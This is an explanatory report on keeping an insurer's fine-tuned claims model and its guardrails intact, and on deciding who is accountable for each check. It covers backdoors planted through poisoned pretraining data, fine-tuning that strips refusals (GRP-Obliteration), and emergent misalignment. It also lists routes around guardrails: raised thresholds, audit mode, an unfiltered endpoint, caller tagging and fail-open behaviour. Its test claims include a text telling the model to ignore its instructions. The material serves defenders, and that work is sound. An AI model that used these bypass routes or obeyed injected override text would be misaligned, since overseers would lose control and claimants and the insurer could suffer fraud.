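The remaining checks require the model's maker, because only the maker can search the pretraining data, supply versions of the model saved before later rounds of training, or train an otherwise identical clean model, which would cost about as much as training the original. The saved versions would help against tampering in a late round but much less against poisoned web text. Hu and colleagues scattered their poisoned documents at random through the corpus, so all but the earliest versions would already have been trained on some of them.

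Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check what the agent is about to do, since the attacker's command has to run whatever the trigger was. The insurer's equivalent is the guardrail rule that sends every payment above a certain sum to a person. It would stop a large fraudulent payment even if every scan had missed the backdoor, provided the rule is still in place and nobody has raised the sum.

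## How can an owner tell that guardrails are in place and unaltered?

The insurer can compare a guardrail's live settings with an approved copy to see whether anyone has changed a rule, such as the payment limit. To find out whether payments pass through the guardrail at all, the insurer has to send test claims and count the checks the guardrail performs.

### The parts of a guardrail

Suppose the insurer filters text with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that also works with models hosted elsewhere. The insurer's payment limit is a business rule rather than a text filter, so the insurer keeps it in its own gateway, the program that passes claims to the model and returns the model's recommendations. Someone could tamper with six parts of this arrangement.

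| Part | Example | A small change that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | A ban on discussing other people's claims | Someone adds an exception |
| Thresholds | Payments above 5,000 go to a person | 5,000 becomes 50,000 |
| Block lists | Repair shops under investigation | One name disappears |
| Classifier weights | A small model that flags attempts to manipulate the claims model | Someone substitutes a weaker model |
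| System prompt | Standing instructions to the claims model | Someone adds a sentence |
| Routing | The setting that sends every claim through the filter | The application calls the model directly |

The system prompt also belongs in the check because it often contains rules that the filters don't repeat. The insurer can verify a classifier that it hosts in the same way as any other model. It can't do this with a classifier it buys as a service, because the provider holds the weights and may replace them without changing the customer's settings.

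### Deleting, weakening and bypassing

Deleting a guardrail is the easiest change to notice, because the change log has an entry, the guardrail is missing, and requests that name it should start to fail. Weakening a guardrail also leaves a log entry, but the service keeps running and most claims get the same result as before. Bypassing a guardrail may leave no entry, because it doesn't involve editing the guardrail.

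| What happened | Change log | Live settings | Number of checks | Test claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Entry | Missing | Drops to zero | Fail |
| Weakened | Entry | Differ from the approved copy | Normal | Fail if they test the changed setting |
| Bypassed | Possibly nothing | Match | Drops | Fail if they take the same route as real claims |

Counting checks is therefore the best way to detect a bypass. If the insurer checks each of 2,000 daily claims on the way in and on the way out, it should see 4,000 checks a day. If it sees 3,400, then 600 are missing, and somebody needs to find out which claims missed them. The insurer can also make a bypass harder by configuring the model server to accept requests only from the gateway.

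### Comparing the live settings with the approved ones

The insurer's routine check could work like this:

1. Keep the approved settings in version control. AWS lets customers declare a Bedrock guardrail in a template file, which can sit next to the gateway settings, the block lists and the system prompt.
2. Put the settings into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and numbers written in one way. Leave out values that change by themselves, such as the time of the last update.
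3. Hash the result. Someone who can't edit the live guardrail reviews the settings and signs the digest.
4. Every 15 minutes, have a separate program read the live settings, put them into the same form and compare the digests. Its account should be able to read the guardrail but not change it.
5. If the digests differ, send the changed lines to someone outside the team that runs the guardrail.
6. Restore the approved version, keep a copy of the altered one, and re-examine the claims decided in the meantime.

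As with the claims records, the standard form keeps harmless differences in layout from changing the digest. But the program must not sort a list of rules that the gateway applies from top to bottom, because changing their order can change the outcome.

The program should read the settings from the running service instead of from its configuration file, because a gateway that hasn't restarted since the last update may still be using the old settings.

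A scheduled comparison can miss a brief change. If someone raises the payment limit for ten minutes and then restores it, an hourly comparison has about a one in six chance of catching the change, and a comparison every 15 minutes has about a two in three chance. The change log should contain both edits, so the insurer needs to watch the log as well.

### Test claims with known outcomes

Claims could bypass the guardrail even if its settings match. To test whether they do, the insurer can send invented claims through the same entry point as real ones.

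| Test claim | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of 5,001 | Goes to a person | Someone raised the limit, or the claim bypassed the gateway |
| Payment of 4,999 | The recommendation to pay goes through | Someone lowered the limit, or the gateway is blocking everything |
| Small claim from a listed repair shop | Goes to a person | The block list has changed or isn't in use |
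| Text telling the model to ignore its instructions | Blocked | The text filter is off, weaker or bypassed |
| Text asking staff to ignore an earlier estimate | Passes | The text filter has become too strict |

The test sums need to be close to the limit, because a payment of 20,000 would still go to a person if someone had raised the limit to 10,000. The first three claims also need to be ones the model would reliably pay, because otherwise a referral could come from the model rather than the guardrail.

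An insider who recognised the test claims could send them through the guardrail while letting real claims bypass it. The insurer should therefore vary the names and details in the test claims, and cancel any test payments only after they have left the gateway.

Text filters are less predictable than a payment limit, so the insurer should keep several dozen test texts and record the usual result for each. One changed result may mean little, but ten on the same day indicates that something in the system has changed. These tests may be the insurer's only sign that the provider has replaced the classifier.

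### Who can change a Bedrock guardrail

Bedrock separates permission to use a guardrail from permission to change one. To filter text for a model outside Bedrock, an application needs only the ApplyGuardrail permission, according to AWS's *Set up permissions to use Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Creating, updating, deleting and versioning a guardrail each require a separate permission. The sample policy for managing guardrails grants all of these, plus read permission, for every guardrail. The insurer should split this policy so that the comparison program can read guardrails but not edit them.

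In March 2026, the security vendor XM Cyber contributed an article to The Hacker News that lists eight types of attack an intruder could make on systems built with Bedrock, using an account that has too many permissions. Some weaken or delete guardrails, and others change stored prompts or erase logs. A change to a stored prompt takes effect without a new release of the application, so a company that reviews only new releases would miss it. XM Cyber sells protection against such attacks. Its article is good evidence of what these permissions allow, but it describes no real victims and doesn't show how often anyone abuses them.

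A company can also limit what its own departments can change. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* announced the general availability of a feature that lets a central account impose a guardrail on a company's other accounts. An administrator creates a numbered version of the guardrail, which nobody can edit afterwards, and names it in an organisation-wide policy. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) explains that if an application also names its own guardrail, Bedrock applies both and enforces the stricter setting. A developer therefore can't avoid the central rules by choosing a laxer guardrail.

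The comparison also has to include the settings for enforcement itself. One setting lets an administrator exclude particular models. Another determines whether callers may tag which parts of their input need checking, and a caller could use the tags to keep harmful text away from the filter. AWS says to choose "ignore" to prevent this, but the sample policy beside that advice uses "honor", so an administrator who copied it would still let callers avoid the filter.

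A mistake in the guardrail's identifier is easier to notice because it makes all Bedrock calls fail across the accounts that the policy covers, according to AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies*.

Permission policies can also require the use of a guardrail. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) introduced a condition that rejects any model request that doesn't name the required guardrail. Datadog's *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation* is a ready-made check that finds policies without such a condition.

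All these controls apply to models that run in Bedrock. The insurer's model runs on its own rented servers, so Bedrock filters a claim only if the gateway sends it there. If someone removed that step from the gateway, no AWS policy would block the claim.

### What the audit log records

CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, records changes to guardrails by default. It records individual guardrail checks (ApplyGuardrail events) only if the customer turns this on and pays extra, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. The insurer should pay for this because it needs to count these events. A company that uses an enforced guardrail can also look for the word ENFORCED, which appears in the log entry when the caller supplied no guardrail and Bedrock applied the central one. If several guardrails checked the same request, the entry doesn't show which one produced which result.

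In September 2026, AWS (2026) added enforced guardrail configurations and organisation policies to AWS Config, a service that tracks settings over time. Customers can use it for part of the comparison, but it doesn't cover the settings in the insurer's own gateway.

Companies can use existing alerts instead of writing their own. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened* (2026) is a detection rule that searches the CloudTrail log every five minutes. It raises an alert when someone deletes or updates a guardrail, or deletes or replaces an enforced configuration. The rule can't distinguish a weaker guardrail from a stricter one, so a person has to compare the change with the approved plans.

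Ordinary tuning also triggers the alert, and Elastic suggests exempting the staff responsible if this is expected. That would be a mistake for the insurer, because a dishonest insider would probably be one of those staff and an intruder would want to steal one of their accounts. It would be safer to match each alert to an approved change and investigate any that don't match.

The rule would also miss someone detaching the policy that imposes an organisation-wide guardrail. Companies attach that policy through AWS Organizations, a separate service, but the rule searches only for events from Bedrock. The company therefore needs another alert for detachments.

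Requests can also bypass a guardrail without anyone changing a setting. Bedrock has two endpoints, the web addresses to which applications send requests. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* states that guardrails are available on the recommended endpoint, bedrock-runtime, but not on bedrock-mantle. Some applications can switch endpoints with little more than a change of address. By default, CloudTrail does not log model requests to bedrock-mantle, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. Even if a customer turns on this logging, the entries have a different source name, so a search for the usual Bedrock events misses them.

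A company should block access to bedrock-mantle if it doesn't need it. Otherwise, it should send test prompts there, partly to find out whether its enforced guardrail has any effect.

### Google Cloud and a self-hosted gateway

Google Cloud's filtering service, Model Armor, lets a local administrator remove central protections, whereas Bedrock combines central and local guardrails. An organisation can define minimum protections, called floor settings, but Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* explains that a project's own settings override the inherited ones. A project can also disable the inherited settings. The owner therefore has to read every project's settings, not just the organisation's. It should also check whether each project blocks violations or only detects them.

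Correct settings don't guarantee that Model Armor checks every request. If Model Armor is unreachable or has an error, Google's platform skips the check and continues processing the request, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. Neither a review of the settings nor a test prompt sent before the failure would reveal this, so the owner would need a record of the check on each request to find the unfiltered ones.

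The insurer might prefer to run the gateway software itself. One such program, agentgateway, can send text to a Bedrock guardrail and act on the verdict. Its configuration specifies the guardrail, the guardrail's version, and whether to "reject" or "audit" flagged content. In audit mode, the gateway records the verdict and forwards the content unchanged.

Changing that one word would stop all blocking. The guardrail at AWS would be untouched and the number of checks would stay normal, so neither the AWS change log nor the count would reveal the change. The insurer would notice only by checking the gateway's settings for changes or sending test claims. The configuration should also name a numbered version of the guardrail. If it names the draft version, which agentgateway recommends for development only, someone could change the filters at AWS without changing the digest of the gateway's settings.

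### Proving to an outsider that a guardrail ran

The insurer can inspect its own guardrail, but a claimant can't. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, published a method in March 2026 that lets an outside user confirm that a particular guardrail program handled a particular answer. It uses a trusted execution environment, the type of isolated hardware that can also attest a training run:

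1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program that handles everything going into and out of the AI agent.
2. The hardware loads this program and records its digest.
3. The developer then loads the agent itself, which stays private.
4. For each answer, the hardware signs a statement containing the program's digest and a digest of the question and answer.
5. The user verifies the signature, compares the program's digest with one calculated from the public code, and hashes the question and answer to see whether they match.

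The researchers tested this with an agent on AWS hardware. They altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, one byte of the signed statement in 100 and the answer in another 100. Verification detected the change in all 210 trials.

Running inside the protected hardware made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower. In one test, the average time to generate an answer rose from 2.1 to 2.8 seconds. The paper gives an average slowdown of 34%, but its four measurements average 30%. Signing took another 0.1 seconds, and verification took 0.005 seconds. The protected machine cost $0.192 an hour, which is 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server but only about $130 more a month.

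A valid proof shows that the guardrail ran, but not that it classified the content correctly. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, the safety classifier in one of their guardrails. It flagged 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of the content it flagged was safe. The other 46% of the unsafe content would have reached the user with a valid proof attached. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and look for harmful answers that it lets through.

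The proof covers only the program inside the protected hardware. In these tests, the program called Llama Guard on an outside service over the internet. The proof therefore showed that the program was written to call that service for a verdict, but the user had to trust the service to run the right classifier. In the version built for chat apps, the signed statement also left out the question, so a developer could show a genuine answer next to a different question and the signature would still verify.

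If the insurer published the guardrail's code with the payment limit in it, fraudsters would know to claim slightly less than the limit. The insurer could keep that rule outside the proof, but then the proof would not cover the rule that matters most for large payments.

### When fine-tuning weakens refusals

Makers usually train their models to refuse harmful requests. That behaviour comes from the weights, so fine-tuning can weaken it even when nobody has tampered with anything and every guardrail file keeps its digest. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. If so, the insurer's fine-tuning could easily interfere with the safety training, because it teaches the model to begin every answer with "pay" or "refer".

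Even harmless training data can make a model more likely to give harmful answers. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on a standard set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that it answered harmfully rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Cisco's *State of AI Security* report (2025) describes versions of a Llama 2 model, adapted by researchers for medicine, finance and law, that were over 22 times as likely as the original to produce a harmful response. The absolute increase may still be small if the original almost never gave harmful answers.

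Deliberate training can weaken a model's guardrails far more. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a method called GRP-Obliteration, which rewards a model for complying with a single harmful prompt. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 13% to 93% across 44 categories, nearly all unrelated to the training prompt. The researchers trained on that prompt alone, so one bad record among the insurer's 100,000 would not necessarily have the same effect.

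The outside guardrail then has more harmful answers to catch. Suppose it misses 46% of them, as Llama Guard did in the tests by Jin and colleagues. If the model answers 0.3% of harmful requests, about one harmful request in 700 gets a harmful answer past the guardrail. If it answers 16.1%, about one in 14 does, even though the guardrail is the same.

The insurer can detect the loss with a regression test, which repeats a fixed set of requests after every change. It should run the set on both the base model and the fine-tuned one, with the same chat template, system prompt, sampling settings and grading method. The first run should leave out the external guardrail, because it could hide the change in the model. A second run with the guardrail in place shows how much harmful output would reach users.

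The requests should fit the application's job. If the application accepts only the answers "pay" and "refer", it matters little whether the model would still refuse to explain how to make a weapon, and much more whether it will reveal another claimant's details or obey an instruction hidden in a repair invoice. The set should also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because fine-tuning can make a model refuse too much as well as too little.

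Testing only whether a model refuses harmful requests can miss harmful changes in its other behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The fine-tuned model still refused most harmful requests, but it gave hostile or otherwise misaligned answers to a selected set of ordinary questions 20% of the time, which the original model never did.

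A small difference between the two models could be due to chance. If the base model answers 10 of 500 harmful requests and the fine-tuned model answers 20, the insurer should repeat the test with more requests. If the fine-tuned model answers 80, the insurer should hold back the release, add examples of proper refusals to the training data and fine-tune the base model again.

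## Who is accountable for each check?

An insurer that runs its own model on rented servers has to perform most of the checks itself and is accountable for most of them. It still needs evidence from the model's maker, the data supplier and the server provider, but it has no contract with the maker. The published frameworks for dividing this work agree on the broad pattern but are much less clear about downloaded models that the customer has fine-tuned, like the insurer's.

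### From cloud security to AI

When companies first moved their software onto rented computers, it was unclear whether the provider or the customer was liable for a breach, according to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026). The industry responded with the shared responsibility model, which lists each side's security tasks. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* separates security "of" the cloud, such as buildings and hardware, from security "in" the cloud, such as the customer's data and applications. Both sides share some tasks, such as patching. AWS patches its infrastructure, and the customer patches the operating system on its rented server.

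The split of responsibility between provider and customer depends on the service, but the customer is always responsible for its data, devices and accounts, according to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*. The customer is therefore accountable if someone uses a stolen administrator password to change a guardrail, even if the provider's service worked correctly.

Microsoft extended this approach to AI with three layers. The platform layer contains the infrastructure, the training data and the model's weights. The application layer is the program that people use, with its plugins and data connections. The usage layer covers how people use the program, including access rules and user training. Whoever performs the work in a layer is generally responsible for its security. If a customer runs its own model on rented infrastructure, Microsoft holds the customer responsible for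 securing the model, the data and the applications.

Microsoft advises companies to start with finished applications and to build custom models only if they have deep expertise. Microsoft sells finished applications, so it stands to gain from this advice, but the advice is sound for a company with nobody to run the checks.

### Five layers instead of three

CoSAI's framework of May 2026 keeps the application and platform layers, widens the usage layer to include business decisions and regulation, and adds separate layers for information and for the model provider. CoSAI says the older frameworks don't address training data governance. That is a little unfair to Microsoft, which mentions safeguarding training data but puts it in the same layer as the servers.

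This makes little difference to a customer when one company supplies both the model and the servers, but it matters a lot to the insurer, which gets its weights from one organisation and its servers from another. Those two organisations may never have dealt with each other, so a single layer can't show which of them should do what.

The table condenses CoSAI's allocation for three ways of buying AI. CoSAI also describes a fourth, platforms for building AI agents.

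| Layer | Managed application | Managed platform | Rented infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Customer: policies and user training. Provider: usage reports and administrative controls | Customer: governance, compliance and user training. Provider: usage monitoring | Customer: primary ownership. Provider: its own compliance and separation between customers |
| Information | Customer: data classification and choice of training data. Provider: content filtering and encryption | Customer: privacy controls and training data. Provider: encryption and identity systems | Customer: owns the layer. Provider: data isolation |
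| Application | Customer: settings and business rules. Provider: design and safety systems | Customer: design, safety systems and secure integration. Provider: development tools | Customer: owns the layer. Provider: access controls for the infrastructure |
| Platform | Customer: usage limits and any choice of model. Provider: model serving and guardrails | Customer: choice of model and fine-tuning decisions. Provider: model catalogue, computing power and basic guardrails | Customer: operating system, model serving, guardrails and monitoring. Provider: computing power, storage and networking |
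| Model provider | Customer: nothing. Provider: the model, its safety and its training data | Customer: evaluating models and choosing a vendor. Provider: the models, depending on their licences | Customer: obtaining, licensing and deploying the model, and its safety. Provider: "varies by model source" |

The right-hand column covers the insurer's case. The table is vaguest about what the insurer can expect from the maker of its base model, which it lists as "varies by model source".

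### What Amazon and Google publish

CoSAI noted in May 2026 that AWS had published no shared responsibility model for AI. AWS's general model still has no AI layer, but AWS does publish two related guides. One, the *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, sorts projects into five scopes by how much of the model and its data the customer owns. The insurer is in Scope 4, for companies that fine-tune someone else's model. In Scope 5, the customer trains a model from scratch and owns all of it. The matrix helps a company decide which risks to consider, but it doesn't assign individual checks to AWS, the customer or the model's maker.

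The other guide, the AI Security Framework, sorts controls by use case, technical layer and stage of deployment. AWS says its security services protect customer-hosted models in the same way as any other computing workload. That covers access and network attacks, but the insurer can't assume that anyone at AWS will compare the insurer's weight file with a signed digest. AWS has advertised a talk on a "shared responsibility model for AI agents", so it may publish a fuller division of duties.

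Google Cloud publishes a list of duties for its AI platform. Google secures the infrastructure and the platform, and maintains its own legal compliance. The customer has to use current versions of Google's software images, control access, secure its applications, watch for incidents and comply with the laws that apply to its business. The list does not include checking training data or model files for tampering. Google also promotes "shared fate", in which it works more closely with customers as they secure their systems. This may make the customer's tasks easier, but the customer is still responsible for them. Google Cloud acknowledges that customers who build their own models take on a large portion of the process and its responsibilities.

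### Who validates, signs, loads and filters

CoSAI's framework goes further than the others because it also assigns duties to eight roles, and four of these duties matter most for tampering.

**Validating data.** The data provider checks the quality of its data and tracks where it came from. The model provider must then validate the sources it trains on. In the insurer's project, the firm that types up paper claims must check and track the data, and the insurer must validate the sources because it does the fine-tuning.

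**Signing models.** The model provider supplies cryptographic signatures, and also publishes version histories and known vulnerabilities.

**Load-time checks** belong to the role that CoSAI calls AI model serving, which must ensure the integrity of models and datasets when they load and while they run. On a managed platform, the provider does this. On rented servers, the insurer does it because it installs the serving software.

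**Maintaining guardrails.** The framework is inconsistent about who is accountable for guardrails. Its section on rented infrastructure says the customer must implement all of them. One of its general tables makes the application developer accountable for an application's safety systems, but another makes the model provider accountable for content filtering. The section on rented infrastructure should take priority, because the general tables don't distinguish between ways of buying AI. It makes sense to hold the model provider accountable for a filter it runs as part of its own service, but not for a payment limit in the insurer's gateway, which the provider has never seen.

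### Can every activity have exactly one accountable party?

CoSAI's central rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. In project management, the responsible party does the work, and the accountable party answers for whether it gets done. One person can be both. The rule is meant to prevent the usual argument after an incident, in which the model's maker blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer and the application team blames the model.

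The framework itself doesn't always follow the rule. In its summary matrix, 11 of the 20 entries for the customer are marked "shared". The "accountable party" column in its evidence table lists two parties for three of the five layers. For the most autonomous AI agents, the text explicitly gives the agent platform and the application developer shared accountability.

Chuvala (2026), a security consultant, recommends keeping the rule by dividing the work into smaller pieces until each has one owner (*An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*). For example, if one company runs an application and another runs the model behind it, "keeping the service available" has two owners. Splitting that task into keeping the application available and keeping the model available gives each part one owner.

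The same approach works for integrity checks. Protecting the base model involves the maker, the hub and the insurer, but signing the release, verifying the download and checking the file at load time can each have one owner. CoSAI applies its rule sometimes to components and sometimes to activities. The rule works only for activities, because several organisations handle the same component, such as a weight file.

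If the work is divided finely enough, though, almost any arrangement will satisfy the rule, and the system can still fail when every owner does their part properly. For example, nobody may have listed the need to protect a file between hashing and loading. CoSAI also says the rule is meant to prevent overlaps, but some overlap is useful in security. The insurer wants the maker to sign the model and the insurer's own staff to verify the signature. These are two checks on the same file, so each needs its own owner.

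The rule also can't narrow responsibility for an incident to one party. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) gives the example of an attack that gets past a chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data. Four parties are responsible for different parts of it: the model provider for the model's known weakness, the platform provider for protecting the infrastructure, the application developer for the guardrails, and the organisation that deployed the chatbot for deciding which data it could reach. This division is sensible, but investigators still have to work out which of the four controls failed.

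### The insurer's fine-tuned weights

Two entries in CoSAI's tables are a particular problem for the insurer. The first is the summary matrix's column for rented infrastructure, which marks every layer as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". These labels can't both apply to the same control. The matrix defines "customer-owned" to mean that the provider offers no default controls, and "provider-managed" to mean that the provider owns and operates the layer and the customer inherits its controls.

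Both can be true if they describe different parts of a layer. In the platform layer, the insurer owns the model-serving software and the provider manages the machines underneath. This explanation doesn't work for the model provider layer, because a company that only rents out servers has no model to manage. All 20 provider entries in the matrix are also "provider-managed", whichever service the customer buys, so they don't distinguish between the services. The insurer should rely on the more detailed allocation in the table above.

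The second entry makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning, while the application developer does the work. This is reasonable if the provider offers fine-tuning as a service, since it builds the training software and may hold the resulting weights. But if the insurer downloads the weights and trains them on its own claims, the provider doesn't see the data, the settings or the result, and may not know that the insurer exists.

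It seems better to treat the insurer as the model provider for its fine-tuned version, because CoSAI's definition of a model provider includes organisations that tune models as well as those that build them. This is somewhat uncertain, since the definition also refers to modifying models "for distribution", and the insurer keeps its model to itself. But CoSAI's section on rented infrastructure gives the customer full accountability for training data and model behaviour, which leads to the same result. The maker remains the model provider for the base model.

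Responsibility for a model's built-in safeguards should be split in the same way. CoSAI assigns built-in safety prompts to the model provider even on rented infrastructure. But the insurer can edit the chat template that contains such prompts, and its fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals. The provider should be accountable for the safeguards as released, and the insurer for any later change. Running the same tests on the base model and the fine-tuned one shows which party is responsible for a failure.

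### Should the owner answer for everything?

One view is that whoever owns the stack is accountable for everything in it. The insurer chose the model, decided what it could do and makes money from it. A claimant has dealt only with the insurer and can't be expected to trace a bad decision back to a web page in someone else's training data. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The argument failed, and the airline had to pay $812.02. That case involved a wrong answer rather than tampering, but the reasoning would appeal to anyone harmed by a tampered model.

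This view is weak because it makes the insurer answer for things it can't check. Even a diligent insurer can't search pretraining data that it doesn't have. It's likely that either the insurer will sign a statement it can't support, or careful companies will avoid open-weight models while careless ones keep using them.

The opposing view is that the maker should stay accountable for what only it can inspect. In guidelines published with international partners, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) asks developers to take ownership of security outcomes for their customers. One maker can screen a corpus once for thousands of users, which takes far less work than having each user test for backdoors. But having the data doesn't guarantee that the maker can find poisoned examples. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, an honest developer still released a backdoored model. A publisher that gives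 its model away may also stop doing so if it is held accountable for every use.

A third view assigns each duty to the party able to perform the check. Microsoft's approach is close to this. Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) similarly argues that responsibility follows control, and adds that each party should pass audit evidence to the next. A European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), names the groups primarily responsible for each principle and recognises that one organisation can belong to more than one group. According to AI News, the standard requires developers to supply digests of model components, and requires operators who choose poorly documented models to justify the choice and record the risks.

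This is the fairest way to assign the work, but it would leave nobody accountable for a large pretraining corpus, because nobody can show that one is free of poisoned data. It could also reward a company for making itself unable to check, for example by deleting the records of where its data came from.

The views conflict less if accountability for performing a check is separated from accountability for compensating a claimant. The third view works best for performing checks. The first view is hard to avoid for compensation, because the claimant needs someone to turn to even when nobody did anything wrong. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever failed to perform their check. This works if that party is a supplier with a contract, but probably not if it is a publisher without one.

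### Publishers with no contract

The insurer accepted a licence when it downloaded the base model, but it didn't buy anything. Under common open licences, such as Apache 2.0, the work comes without a warranty. CoSAI's framework doesn't change this, because it leaves liability and remedies to law and contracts. The framework suggests that customers require documents from model providers, including details of the training data and the results of security tests. The insurer can read what the publisher has released, but it can't demand the rest.

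Getting the model through a large platform gives the customer only limited assurance. Microsoft classes models from partners and the community as non-Microsoft products, and their providers support them to varying standards. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* says that a provider's accountability for a hosted model is subject to the model's licence, and that Microsoft doesn't scan every model in the catalogue, though it does scan and test the most visible ones. Customers of Amazon's catalogue must review the licence terms and decide whether they are acceptable.

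A platform can take over some of the checks on the package. Hugging Face (2026) describes a collection of open-weight models that it prepares with Microsoft. The two companies inspect each repository for code that would run when the model loads, accept only Safetensors weights, and test each model with the software that will run it. They also validate the weights against the published model card, which describes the model. Relying on these checks would save the insurer work, but it is weaker than verifying the maker's signature, which the article doesn't mention. Microsoft also updates the serving software automatically, so the insurer would have to repeat its own tests on a schedule, not only when it makes a change itself.

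In July 2026 the service was a preview and didn't yet accept customers' own fine-tuned weights. The insurer could have run the base model there but not its claims model.

If the insurer has no contract with a base model's publisher, someone at the insurer must therefore explicitly accept the remaining risk. That person can favour publishers that sign their releases, document their data and respond to problem reports. If no such model is good enough, the insurer could pay for one whose maker accepts some liability, or limit what the model can do without human approval.

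### One row for each check

The table below assigns the insurer's checks. Where a duty is internal, the last column names a manager rather than just "the insurer", because the insurer's teams can blame one another as easily as separate companies can. The claims manager is responsible for the data and the payment rules, the model lead for the training, and the operations manager for the servers and the gateway. The security manager is accountable for most of the checks on other teams' work, and the risk manager decides which outside risks to accept.

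| Check | Who performs it | Who supplies the evidence | Who answers for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed records are accurate before delivery | Data supplier | Data supplier | Data supplier, under its contract |
| Delivered records match the paper claims | Claims staff | Data supplier (signature); claims archive (originals) | Claims manager |
| Cleaning and labelling made only approved changes | A reviewer who made none of them | Data engineers and labellers | Claims manager |
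| Poisoning filters before training | Model team | Model team | Model lead |
| Screening of the base model's pretraining data | Model's maker | Model's maker, if it publishes any | Model's maker, but the insurer can't enforce this |
| Signing of the base model | Model's maker | Model's maker | Model's maker, but the insurer can't enforce this |
| Decision to accept the base model's remaining risk | Risk manager | Model's maker; security team | Risk manager |
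| Downloaded files match the release | Security team | Model's maker (signature or digests) | Security manager |
| Package contains no harmful code or altered template | Security team | Model's maker (official template) | Security manager |
| Weights came from the approved data | Operations team | Training platform's signed record | Operations manager |
| Fine-tuned model has no detectable backdoor or loss of refusals | Security team | Model team (both sets of weights and the settings) | Security manager |
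| Files are unchanged at load time | Operations team | Security team (signed digests) | Operations manager |
| Guardrail rules are suitable | Claims manager | Operations team (proposed settings) | Claims manager |
| Only approved staff can change the guardrail | Operations team | Permission lists and access logs | Operations manager |
| Live guardrail matches the approved one and checks every claim | Security team | Gateway and AWS logs; test claims | Security manager |
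| Bought text filter works as described | AWS | AWS; the insurer's repeated test texts | AWS, within its contract |
| Rented machines are secure | Server provider | Server provider's audit reports | Server provider, under its contract |
| All the internal checks took place | Internal auditor | Signed results from each team | Head of internal audit |

The person who "answers for failure" is accountable if the check isn't done properly. The security manager can promise that the team ran the agreed tests, reported the results honestly and didn't describe a clean result as proof, but can't promise that the model has no backdoor.

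In a small insurer, one person can be accountable for several checks, as long as nobody is accountable for checking their own changes. If the insurer can't separate those roles for the gateway, an outside auditor should also receive the gateway's alerts.

### Tracing a poisoned base model

Suppose someone plants poisoned pages on the web, the base model's maker trains on them without noticing, and the backdoor survives the insurer's fine-tuning. Months later, the claims manager finds a group of small claims, all containing the same odd phrase, that the model paid when it should have referred them to a person.

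The security team checks the files first. The base model's digests still match the maker's signature, and the weights on the servers match the approved copy, so nobody swapped or altered a model. The phrase must have gained its effect during training by either the maker or the insurer.

The maker may still be responsible if the phrase has no effect on the base model alone, because a backdoor planted in pretraining may work only after later training, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment. A better test is to fine-tune the base model again, along with another maker's model, on a small set of claims that staff have checked by hand. If the phrase works only in the first model, the base model is the likely source. If it works in neither, the insurer should suspect its original training claims and question the claims manager and perhaps the data supplier.

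If the test points to the base model, the maker is accountable in CoSAI's sense, because screening the pretraining data was its job. The maker should warn other users but probably owes the insurer nothing. The security manager has to show that the team ran the agreed backdoor tests. If the team did, missing this phrase wasn't a failure of duty. The risk manager has to show that accepting the model was reasonable given what the maker had published at the time.

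All three may well have done their jobs. In that case, the insurer bears the loss, because it chose to use the model and has nobody to recover the money from. The payment limit at least kept the losses to small claims.

### Tracing a weakened guardrail

Suppose someone raises the payment limit in the gateway from 5,000 to 50,000. The rule is in the insurer's own software, so the insurer has to work out which of its controls failed. AWS is not responsible, and neither is the base model's maker, regardless of CoSAI's table entry on content filtering.

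| What the investigation finds | Who answers |
|---|---|
| The claims manager approved 50,000 by mistake | Claims manager |
| An engineer without approval was able to change the limit | Operations manager |
| A thief used an administrator's stolen password | Operations manager |
| The comparison program had stopped, so nobody noticed for a week | Security manager |
| Nobody had confirmed that the comparison program was running | Head of internal audit |

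Several of these can be true at once. If an engineer made the change and the comparison program had stopped, the operations manager answers for the access and the security manager for the delay. Each manager has a different failure to answer for and fix, so this isn't the shared accountability that CoSAI wants to avoid.

In the first case, an integrity check would have found nothing wrong, because the live setting matched the approved one. That is why choosing the limit and checking it have separate rows. CoSAI makes a similar point about a car dealership's chatbot, which customers manipulated into agreeing to sell a new car for one dollar. Nobody had decided who should set limits on what the chatbot could promise, or who should verify that they were in place.

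If the comparison program is working, it catches the change within 15 minutes. At 2,000 claims a day, arriving evenly around the clock, about 21 claims pass through in that time. The claims manager's staff re-examine any claims for which the model recommended a payment between 5,000 and 50,000, and stop the payments if they can.

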